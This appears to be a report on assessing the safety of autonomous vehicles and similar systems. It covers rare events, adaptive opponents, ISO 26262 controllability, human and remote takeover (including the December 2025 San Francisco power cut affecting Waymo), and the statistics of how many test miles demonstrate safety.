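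They can also be worse than the independent case, because later steps often build on earlier ones. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn at step 40 may spend the next 100 steps in streets that its makers never examined. If the chance per step rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over the 1,000 steps, the chance for the whole task goes up to about 86%.

A larger fleet has a similar effect, spread over many vehicles. Suppose an event happens on average once in 10 million miles, at random and at a constant rate. The chance of seeing it at least once in *m* million miles is

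1 − e^(−m/10).

If an event happens on average once every 10 million miles, a test of 1 million miles has a 9.5% chance of including it. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in a quarter can expect the event five times, or about once every 18 days, and has less than a 1% chance of getting through the quarter without one.

There may be many different events of this kind. If 1,000 of them each occur once in 10 million miles, together they occur once every 10,000 miles. The 1-million-mile test will reveal about 95 of them and miss the rest, while the fleet will meet about 993 in its first quarter. The same arithmetic applies to human drivers.

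A larger fleet encounters more surprises per quarter, although each mile is no more dangerous. It also provides evidence that a small test could not. An operator who records the five events and fixes their cause may understand the system better afterward. Longer tasks partly offer the same benefit, although a person on the 1,000-step trip may care more about completing it than about the evidence.

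### Surroundings that react to the system

A system's actions often change its environment, but the calculations above do not account for this. NIST's list of factors that complicate an environment includes the effects of a system's own actions, which the working group calls *stigmergy* and distinguishes from changes the system did not cause.

Suppose a robotaxi always brakes for pedestrians it detects. When the service starts, one in 1,000 people waiting at the kerb steps out in front of the car. After a few months, local people have learned that the cars stop, and one in 100 steps out. The software detects pedestrians as well as it did during the tests, but it now has ten times as many opportunities to miss someone in the road.

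In the notation of the first section, each input *i* is weighted by its frequency, which testers usually treat as a property of the place where the system operates. If people react to the system, the frequency also depends on the model *M*. Every software update can then change the conditions on the street, so data collected with the old version may not describe the conditions the new version will face.

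A small pilot is unlikely to reveal such a change, because a handful of cars will hardly alter how people in a city cross the road, though a few thousand might. The reaction can also improve safety, for instance if other drivers learn to leave more room. Testers cannot tell beforehand whether it will make the roads safer or more dangerous. This uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, whereas the rare events in the previous section were mostly a matter of chance.

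### Opponents who adapt

Pedestrians may surprise a car, but an opponent deliberately looks for the situations it handles worst. Suppose a detector fails on one frame in 10,000 when testers choose frames at random. If someone finds out which visual pattern causes the failures and can reproduce it, the detector may fail almost every time that person is present. The average failure rate is still correct for random frames, but it is of very little use for predicting how often the detector will fail when somebody is trying to defeat it.

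The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for realistic testing that will "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon functions as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." The superseded 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" this result and mentioned "adaptive adversaries" but not their countermeasures.

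Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls the new wording "a softer requirement." It is also closer to what testing can achieve, because no test can ensure success against a tactic that the opponent has not yet invented. The added phrase about countermeasures limits the testers' task to those an opponent could realistically use. Someone still has to decide which ones those are, and the opponent has a strong incentive to find others that work.

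The 2023 text also restricts the task. The earlier directive limited how long an engagement could take, and the newer one adds limits on geographic area and other operational constraints, including environmental ones. If the weapon cannot finish within these limits, it has to stop or ask the operator for more input. In Antsaklis's terms, the limits make *U* smaller, as rails do for a train.

This wording may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text would need to check whether it has been replaced.

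CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include both the drone that carries out the attack and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, testers would have a larger system to examine, and opponents would have more places to interfere with it, including the sensor feeds.

In the French Army's CoHoMa challenge, people in a vehicle work with robots in the field and try to reach a series of lines undetected. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists some behaviours that nobody can yet guarantee there. For example, a robot should stop and warn the operator when it cannot find a way forward, and retrace its route when it loses contact. In peacetime these problems arise by chance, but an opponent can cause them deliberately by blocking a path or jamming a radio, and can time both to do the most harm.

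### Conditions that change over time

INSYTE's scale for environmental dynamism covers how often, how fast and how much the surroundings change, which combines two different problems. A swerving cyclist is a fast change that a system with good sensors and quick reactions can handle. The gradual spread of electric scooters over two years requires no quick reactions, but it makes the test results less relevant.

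Suppose that tests cover every kind of situation in a city on the day of release, and that each month 2% of the situations still covered are replaced by new ones. After a year, the tests no longer cover about 21% of what the system meets. Little of this change would show up in a two-week trial. Antsaklis assumes that an autonomous system can repeat its performance over a long period, so *U* for a year-long service should include all four seasons and any other changes during the year.

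People can also change the task after testing ends. Researchers have studied the Care-O-bot, a robot assistant, in a specially equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an interface that lets users combine the robot's existing actions into new behaviours. Testers cannot examine all of these combinations beforehand, so the researchers added support for checking users' behaviours as well as the developers'. This sensibly moves some of the testing to the time when the new task appears. The report still lists changing homes and the variety of people in them as open problems.

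### The case that capability reduces uncertainty

All of these mechanisms concern what a system encounters and leave out how well it handles it. A capable system may do much better with things its makers never considered. A system trained on thousands of kinds of animals would have had a better chance than Volvo's software of treating a kangaroo as a large animal that might jump into the road, even if its training data had included no kangaroos.

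Antsaklis's account supports this argument and the opposite one equally. A simple controller with fixed settings works only if the machine stays close to the engineers' model of it. An adaptive controller changes its settings as conditions change, so it can achieve the same goal under greater uncertainty. Antsaklis lists learning, planning and failure detection among the other ways to do this. If the goal stays the same, each of them reduces the number of situations the system cannot handle.

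*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared two image-recognition models. One was a conventional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other was CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures correctly. On sketches, the conventional network's score fell to 25.2%, while CLIP scored 60.2%. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, the conventional network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. A tester who used only the ordinary pictures would have thought the two models equally good.

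If broad training works like this in general, a narrow system that has passed many tests may be a worse choice than a broad one that has passed the same tests. A narrow system may also need many special rules that somebody has to write and keep up to date. On this view, people who restrict a system's abilities for safety may be removing abilities it needs in unusual conditions.

One objection is that broad training may mostly make unusual things familiar. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP models after removing images in the same style as the test images from the training data. They concluded that similar examples in the training data explain a significant part of CLIP's performance. A car whose training data included kangaroos is still safer around them, so the objection matters mainly for conditions missing from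 both the training data and the engineers' list.

Another objection is that a broad model may fail less often but still leave its assessors less able to say when it will fail. Porter and colleagues note that broader functions may increase the chance of *emergent behaviour*, which nobody specifically designed, because a system can learn general principles across tasks. Such behaviour may be what lets the car avoid the kangaroo, but it is also hard to predict. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar trade-off. Systems built on explicit symbols and rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better to complicated problems.

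The evidence for the optimistic view is strongest for average performance. CLIP's 72.3% accuracy on unusual photographs is a great improvement on 32.6%, but a vehicle needs a far lower failure rate than either figure implies, and a model with a good average can still fail nearly every time in a few conditions.

### A fixed task and an expanding one

The disagreement becomes smaller if we ask whether the task stays the same. Let *p* be the chance per step of an unforeseen condition and *c* the share of such conditions that the system handles safely. Over *n* independent steps, the chance of meeting at least one that it cannot handle is

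1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

The table uses invented numbers for an old system and a more capable replacement.

| System and task | *p* | *c* | *n* | Chance of a condition it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, original task | 0.1% | 50% | 10 | 0.5% |
| New system, original task | 0.1% | 95% | 10 | 0.05% |
| New system, longer task | 0.1% | 95% | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| New system, longer task in a busier place | 0.3% | 95% | 1,000 | 13.9% |

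The new system is ten times better on the original task, as the optimists predict, but on the longer task in a busier place it is almost 28 times as likely to meet a condition it cannot handle as the old system was on the original task. To bring the chance back to 0.5%, the new system would have to handle about 99.8% of unforeseen conditions instead of 95%. NIST's postulate about risk implies the same result without the numbers, since the gap between what the mission requires and what the system has can widen even while the system improves.

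Added capability raises uncertainty only when people use it to set harder tasks and the tasks grow faster than the system's ability to cope. That seems to be the usual pattern, because a company that pays for a better system generally wants it to do more, as when robotaxi operators add freeways to a city service. But people can also choose to keep the task small. Just Security notes that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to that mode. An assessor of such a system should ask how easily someone could change those rules, and whether anyone has tested the system for the larger task.

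The distinction does not cover every case, because a task can get harder while its specification stays the same. An opponent may respond to the new system with new tactics, and pedestrians may become bolder when they see how well it brakes. In the table, *p* would then rise even though the operator had not changed the route or the ODD.

The value of *c* is also much easier to make up than to measure. A condition stops being unforeseen once a tester has thought of it, so nobody can sample unforeseen conditions and count how many the system handles. Developers can estimate *c* roughly by leaving some known conditions out of the training data, such as all trams or all snow, and testing the system on those. The estimate is fair only if the conditions they left out resemble the ones nobody has thought of. An assessor who sees a high value of *c* in a safety case should therefore ask which conditions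 the developers left out and who chose them.

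## Working out who can still prevent harm

When a system meets a condition it cannot handle, a person may still be able to prevent harm. A driver can take the wheel, or a pedestrian can step back onto the kerb. Car engineers have a standard way of taking such people into account when they decide how reliable a part must be. They devised it for cars with drivers, and it becomes harder to apply as the car does more of the driving.

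### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 list the hazards that a fault in a car's electronics could cause and the driving situations in which each could occur. They rate every combination on three scales:

- *Severity* ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure*, the chance that the car is in that situation, ranges from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
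- *Controllability* ranges from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), with C1 for "simply" and C2 for "normally" controllable.

The ratings determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must guard against the hazard. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, simplifies the standard's table by adding up the three ratings. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, calls only for ordinary quality management. If a hazard gets different levels in different situations, the highest applies.

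Schildbach puts the target for random hardware failures at 10 per billion hours for level D and 100 for levels B and C. Software does not fail at random, so a higher level means a stricter development process instead.

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, and one of the hazards they considered is that it switches off without warning. At the highest severity and exposure, the table they reproduce from the standard's 2011 edition gives these results:

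| Controllability | Sum | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

Brewer and colleagues rated this hazard B for a Level 2 car with an attentive driver and D for the same car with an inattentive one. A hazard is rated D only when severity is S3, exposure is E4 and controllability is C3. If severity and exposure were the same in both cases, controllability with the attentive driver must have been C1 or better.

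A rough calculation shows why attention matters so much. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side. It is travelling at 100 km/h around a bend with a radius of 800 metres when lane centring stops and the car goes straight on. After *t* seconds it has drifted about

v²t² / (2R)

from the middle of the lane, where *v* is its speed and *R* is the radius of the bend. It reaches the edge after about 1.3 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel can correct that easily, but a driver who is reading a message probably can't.

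A driver's attention does not help with every hazard. Brewer and colleagues give a D to the hazard of the system actively steering the car out of its lane, at all levels of automation and even with an attentive driver.

### What happens to the rating without a driver

For a sudden loss of lane centring, Brewer and colleagues assign ASIL D at Levels 3, 4 and 5. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where a car may have no steering wheel or pedals, so they chose C3 as the most cautious option. Schildbach expects the rating to generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles.

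C3 is a reasonable rating, but if every driverless car gets it, the scale no longer distinguishes between them. A car that can reach the hard shoulder gets the same rating as one that can only stop in its lane.

The higher level also applies to parts that engineers designed for cars with drivers. For ordinary power steering, Brewer and colleagues rate a sudden loss of assistance as B. If the steering motor fails, the car can warn the driver and switch the assistance off, because the driver can still turn the wheel. When lane centring steers through the same motor, switching it off may leave nobody steering, unless another system can take over, for instance by braking the wheels on one side. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) concludes that engineers will have to reanalyse such parts and that costs are likely to rise.

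Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, traces the difficulty to three unstated assumptions behind the ratings. Engineers assume that the driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, that the driver is always aware of the surroundings, and that switching off a faulty function makes the car safe. These assumptions do little harm in an ordinary car, but automation makes all three doubtful, so Monkhouse argues that greater automation "potentially invalidates the risk model".

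One of Monkhouse's examples is an engine-control limit under which a car must never accelerate more than 1.5 metres per second squared beyond what the driver has asked for, for longer than one second. The car could gain about 5 km/h of unwanted speed in that second, which a driver can correct by braking. The limit depends on the position of an accelerator pedal, so it can't be applied to a car without one. Monkhouse suggests requirements that an observer outside the car could check, such as keeping a certain time gap behind the vehicle ahead.

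The ratings also rely heavily on expert judgement. Monkhouse thinks this was acceptable in an industry that changed its products slowly and kept much the same controls for a century. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) recommends experiments to improve the ratings of exposure and controllability. Such experiments matter more for automated cars, because experts have less experience of how people behave in them.

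Monkhouse wants to keep controllability. She argues that up to Level 4 the driver and the machine share the task of keeping the car safe, and that engineers should define controllability to reflect this. Her method for finding hazards in shared control is a proof of concept, and she carried out most of the case studies herself, but her criticism of the ratings does not depend on that method.

### A driver who supervises

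A Level 2 car depends on its driver to take over at once. Brewer and colleagues collected several measurements of how quickly people do this. The last column converts these times to distances travelled at 100 km/h.

| What researchers measured | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in braking response time after less than an hour of automated driving | 0.8 to 1.5 s | 22 to 42 m |
| Time for a disengaged driver to start steering after a sound or vibration | About 0.7 s | 19 m |
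| Time for a driver's attention to return to the road | About 10 s | 278 m |

These figures do not contradict one another, because they measure different things. A driver may turn the wheel in response to a buzzer long before understanding the traffic. The 0.7 seconds comes from research on lane-departure warnings, so it is weak evidence about a system that fails silently. The braking figures come from simulators, and all of the measurements are at least eight years old. Together they are good evidence that automation slows drivers' reactions, but an assessor would need to test the actual car to know by how much.

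A driver who takes over needs time to react and may also lack information about the road and the system. Brewer and colleagues point out that the driver may not know the road has become slippery, because the system had been compensating for it. The driver may also be unsure which functions have stopped. Interpreting several lit icons while steering in freeway traffic is hard, and noticing that one has gone out is harder.

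People's attention declines partly because they have too little to do. Brewer and colleagues cite the Yerkes-Dodson law, proposed in 1908, which holds that people perform a task best at a moderate level of arousal and worse under too much or too little pressure. Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants, "Ironies of automation", made a related argument. As Monkhouse summarises it, automation can create more problems for operators if it leaves them to supervise and step in only when something abnormal happens. People are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. Designers also tend to automate the easy parts first, which leaves people with the hard ones.

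Drivers' skill can also decline. Monkhouse notes that steering quickly becomes subconscious because drivers practise it on every journey. Someone who seldom steers loses that practice and may then have to take over in a situation too difficult for the machine.

Improving a car's automation does not always make the car and its driver safer together. Suppose the car gets into trouble 100 times per million miles and the driver misses 1% of those occasions, leaving one uncorrected failure per million miles. Engineers then improve the car so that it gets into trouble only 10 times per million miles. If the driver now sees little reason to watch and misses 10% of those occasions, there is still one uncorrected failure per million miles. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor needs to know both how often the car gets into trouble and how often the driver misses it.

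Lane-keeping assistance corrects the steering when a distracted driver drifts. Monkhouse also finds that a driver who needs this help has probably already lost track of the surroundings, and so is poorly placed to take over if the system fails.

Professional supervisors have the same weakness. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road away from a crossing. The software was slow to recognise her as a pedestrian crossing the car's path. According to Monkhouse, investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, for not paying attention. They also said that Uber's poor understanding of its system's limits contributed to the crash.

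### A person who takes over on request

Level 3 places a more realistic demand on the person's attention, because they only have to respond to a request to take over, but the car has to give enough notice. If the person needs 10 seconds, a car travelling at 100 km/h must issue the request at least 278 metres before the difficulty.

The car can easily warn the person in advance that a motorway is ending, because the end is on the map, but it can't do so when a sensor fails suddenly or a load falls off the lorry in front. It then has to drive safely by itself until the person is ready, so for those seconds it needs many of the abilities of a driverless car. This helps explain why Brewer and colleagues give a sudden loss of lane centring the same D rating at Level 3 as at Levels 4 and 5.

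The handover is itself a hazard because the car may give too little notice, keep steering after the driver has taken over, or leave the driver confused about who is in charge. The rating for these failures also rises from B at Level 2, with an attentive driver, to D at Level 3.

People may also take over at the wrong time because they and the machine have different information. Monkhouse describes a car using adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. An attentive driver can often see that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and brakes early. The system does not react until that car is well into the driver's lane. The driver has better information in this case, but one who does not know the system's limits may keep trusting it for too long.

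### A remote adviser

Some companies use staff in a control room to help cars that have nobody at the wheel. A remote driver steers the car over a radio link. A remote adviser answers a question or confirms a plan, and the car continues to drive itself.

An adviser's response time includes the wait for a free member of staff, the time to understand the scene, and any delay on the link. Monkhouse suggests that remote operators may misjudge depth or lack information they would have had inside the car, though she offers this as a hypothesis for research. Even a quick adviser could not have helped in the bend, where the car reached the edge of its lane in 1.3 seconds. A safety case can therefore rely on an adviser only where the car can wait safely, which depends on where it stops.

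### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos on social media showed several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

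Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, gives the company's explanation. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request for a "confirmation check" to make sure it is making the safest choice. That Saturday the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. In some cases the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

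Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The fleet had since grown, and this cut affected nearly a third of the city. Police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, which the imaginary robotaxi's ODD excluded. When officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

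Waymo then announced that it was beginning to send the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and to adapt the confirmation checks to the current size of the fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, work more closely with the city on them, and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already taken.

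The account is useful because it identifies a cause, but it comes from the company whose cars were blocking the streets. Waymo does not give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays. Nor does it say how many of the 7,000 crossings involved remote help, so the 7,000 figure is only weak evidence of how well the cars perform without it.

The main technical change gives the software more responsibility. If the cars send fewer queries to staff, the queue gets shorter, but staff have fewer chances to catch a wrong decision. Waymo would need to show that the cars decide correctly at dark junctions without a staff check.

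### Why shared causes overwhelm the staff

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs one minute of remote help per hour. This would keep about 17 people busy on average. If the cars need help independently of one another, the number of people busy will typically vary by about four, so a queue would rarely form with a staff of 25.

In a power cut, all the cars meet dark traffic lights at the same time. If each car now needs one minute of help every five minutes, helping them all takes 200 people. With only 25 people, the company can answer 25 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 40 minutes. It spends one of those minutes receiving help, four driving and 35 waiting. The table assumes that requests arrive evenly.

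| Situation | Staff | Cars driving | Cars receiving help | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 25 | 983 | 17 | 0 |
| Power cut | 200 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Power cut | 25 | 100 | 25 | 875 |

The software performs as well in the last row as in the row above, and each staff member works just as fast. The company set its staffing by assuming that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption was wrong, and a longer record of ordinary days would not have revealed the error.

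A company could keep 200 people on call, but that would be expensive for a rare event. It could also reduce the number of requests or take most of the cars off the road. In this example, 25 people can support 125 cars during a power cut, so pausing the service is sensible even if each car would cope well with prompt help.

The order in which staff respond also matters. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may need to move one car before they can free the rest, which is difficult if the assistance system handles each car separately.

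An earthquake could be worse than the San Francisco outage, because it could put out the traffic lights, block streets and cut the mobile network at once. The cars would then need more help just when staff might be unable to reach them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

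### When nobody can take over

For the fastest hazards, neither a passenger nor a remote adviser can act in time, but people outside the car sometimes can. Brewer and colleagues quote a definition of controllability from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 that refers to "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes a narrower definition that mentions only the driver. A driverless car has no controllability to rate under the narrower definition, whereas the wider one still counts a cyclist who can brake in time.

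Cyclists can help prevent harm only if they can tell what the car is about to do. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring *predictability*, the extent to which other road users can anticipate a vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to their own response. A car that brakes inconsistently could score badly even if it obeys every traffic rule. The idea is sensible, but a safety case that relies on it leaves part of the work of preventing harm to people who never agreed to do it, including children and people with poor sight.

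Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, also propose grades, which have no official standing, for the automatic fallback that takes the driver's place. They compare the fallback a system is designed to perform with the one that tests show it can achieve in a particular place. For instance, a truck may have everything it needs to pull over but be on a road where the shoulder is blocked. The same comparison works for human help. In the staffing example, the cars are supposed to get an answer within about a minute, but during a power cut they get one after 35 minutes.

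### Questions to ask about human intervention

These questions apply to any claim that a person can step in, including a claim about someone who approves a software agent's actions.

- Who would intervene, and what could they do? A passenger with a stop button cannot steer around an obstacle, and stopping may be the wrong response on a railway crossing.
- Which hazards does the claim cover? An attentive driver can easily handle a sudden loss of lane centring but may be unable to stop a car that suddenly steers itself out of its lane.
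- How would the person find out that something is wrong? A measured response to an alarm is no evidence about a failure that sets off no alarm.
- How much time is there, and how much do people need? The measurements should come from ordinary users who have had nothing to do for a long time. Alert test drivers who expect a failure will react faster.
- How often do people intervene now, and how often will they after the next improvement? If the answer is once a year, the company should explain how they will stay attentive and keep their skills.
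- What could make many systems need help at once? The staffing plan should cover that event as well as the average day, and should allow for the possibility that it also cuts the communication link.
- When did the company last check its procedures against the size of its fleet? Waymo's confirmation checks dated from its early deployment.
- What does the system do if nobody answers? The assessor should ask where it will be standing at that moment, how long it can safely stay there, and whom it will be blocking.

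## How many miles or hours of testing would be enough

When nobody can take over from a driverless car, the evidence for its safety has to come from the car's own driving. The obvious test is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. The distance needed depends on how rare crashes should be and on what the testers already know about the car.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a regulator will accept at most one failure in *M* miles on average, and a tester drives *n* miles without any. This is good evidence only if a worse car would probably have failed along the way. A car exactly at the limit has a 1/*M* chance of failing in each mile, so its chance of completing the test without a failure is

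(1 − 1/M)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/M).

For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires *n* to be at least *M* × ln 20, or about 3*M*. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million miles, the tester has to drive about 3 million miles without a failure. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6.

The same rule works in kilometres or hours. Simon Burton, in a 2020 article for the University of York, puts the average distance between collisions in Germany at 3.85 million km. The rule multiplies this by 2.996, so it requires 11.5 million km of driving without a collision. Burton gives 11.6 million, which matches a multiplier of 3 after rounding.

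Deaths are much rarer. The usual figure for the United States, from 2013, is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in about 92 million miles. At that rate, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. The national rate changes from year to year, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the requirement would fall to 250 million.

"95% confidence" here means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% chance the car is safe enough. The rule also fails many good cars. A car twice as safe as the limit has a 78% chance of having at least one failure in 3*M* miles and so failing the test, and a car ten times as safe still has a 26% chance.

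If the plan allows one failure, the required distance rises to 4.74*M*, and if it allows two, to 6.30*M*. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. If a tester plans for 3*M* crash-free miles, has one crash and then extends the test to 4.74*M*, a car whose true crash rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, that every mile carries the same risk independently of the others, and that the test roads resemble the roads where the car will drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept these assumptions as a tolerable approximation in many practical cases, but point out that makers update their cars during testing and move them to new places.

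### Why earlier researchers called it infeasible

The argument about driverless cars repeats one that engineers had about aircraft software. Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that regulators translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

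In 1993, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued that statistical testing cannot measure the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. They also considered systems that run several separately written programs and compare their answers. Such a system could be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently, but showing that they did would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

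Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a good record says about the future. If testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand without failure, and about a 1% chance of another 100,000. In slides from a later talk, Strigini (2021) reaches the same conclusion for cars, that operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a much longer period of future use.

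Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, applied the statistics to driverless cars in 2016. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces their results:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
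| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of proving it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence. The second row requires about 96 events because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues quote 4.97 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The same formula gives their lower figure if the tester accepts a roughly even chance that testing will fail to show the improvement when a car is 20% better than human drivers.

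Kalra and Paddock illustrated these distances with a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, questions the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company that has put 100,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them. The classic results concern what people can know before deployment, and a larger fleet does not change them. The mileage needed also depends heavily on which outcome is measured. A test programme can drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, though the injury and death rates would remain uncertain.

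RAND concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would persist even then. Other industries already accept such uncertainty. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators ask developers to show that they followed good practice, rather than to prove statistically that their software has no dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical tests, although these systems usually have less extreme targets because each is one of several layers of protection.

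### Using what is known before the test

Bayesian methods take into account what the engineers knew before the first test drive, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The assessors start with a *prior*, the probability they give to each possible failure rate before the test, and update it as the miles accumulate. The result is the probability that the car meets its target, which is what most people want to know.

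When testing produces few or no failures, a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior, and assessors rarely know enough to justify a full probability distribution. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they need to justify only one or two statements, and the method calculates the most pessimistic answer consistent with them.

In the example given by Zhao and colleagues, the developers aim for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessors are 90% confident before road testing that they have succeeded. The assessors then want 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits on a car just barely worse than human. Over 69 million miles without a death:

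- a car that meets the goal gets through with a probability of about 99%;
- a car just worse than human gets through with a probability of about 47%.

The probability that the car meets the goal is therefore

(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires. In general, when no deaths occur, the distance is approximately

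n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε),

where *θ* is the confidence before the test, *c* is the confidence wanted afterwards, *p* is the death rate the assessors want to rule out, and *ε* is the developers' goal.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the method relies on the assessors' prior confidence. Assessors who were already 95% confident would need no road test, because they would have assumed what the test is meant to show. If they start at 90%, the driving only has to raise their confidence to 95%. They must also be 90% confident that the car is very safe. If they were that confident only that it was twice as safe as human drivers, the distance would double to 137 million miles.

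The method does not create new evidence, so assessors need existing evidence to support their prior. They can base it on simulation, the record of similar systems, and checks of simple safety components, such as a monitor that brings the car to a stop. The record of similar systems also gives reason for caution, because some had serious faults even after expensive development and verification. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

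Test driving also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal. If the assessors' only prior belief is about whether the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, no number of miles driven safely will justify claiming that it is a thousand times safer.

Under this method, a single death greatly increases the mileage required. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The increase is large because the worst case has to allow for the possibility that any car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. A single death would then be strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

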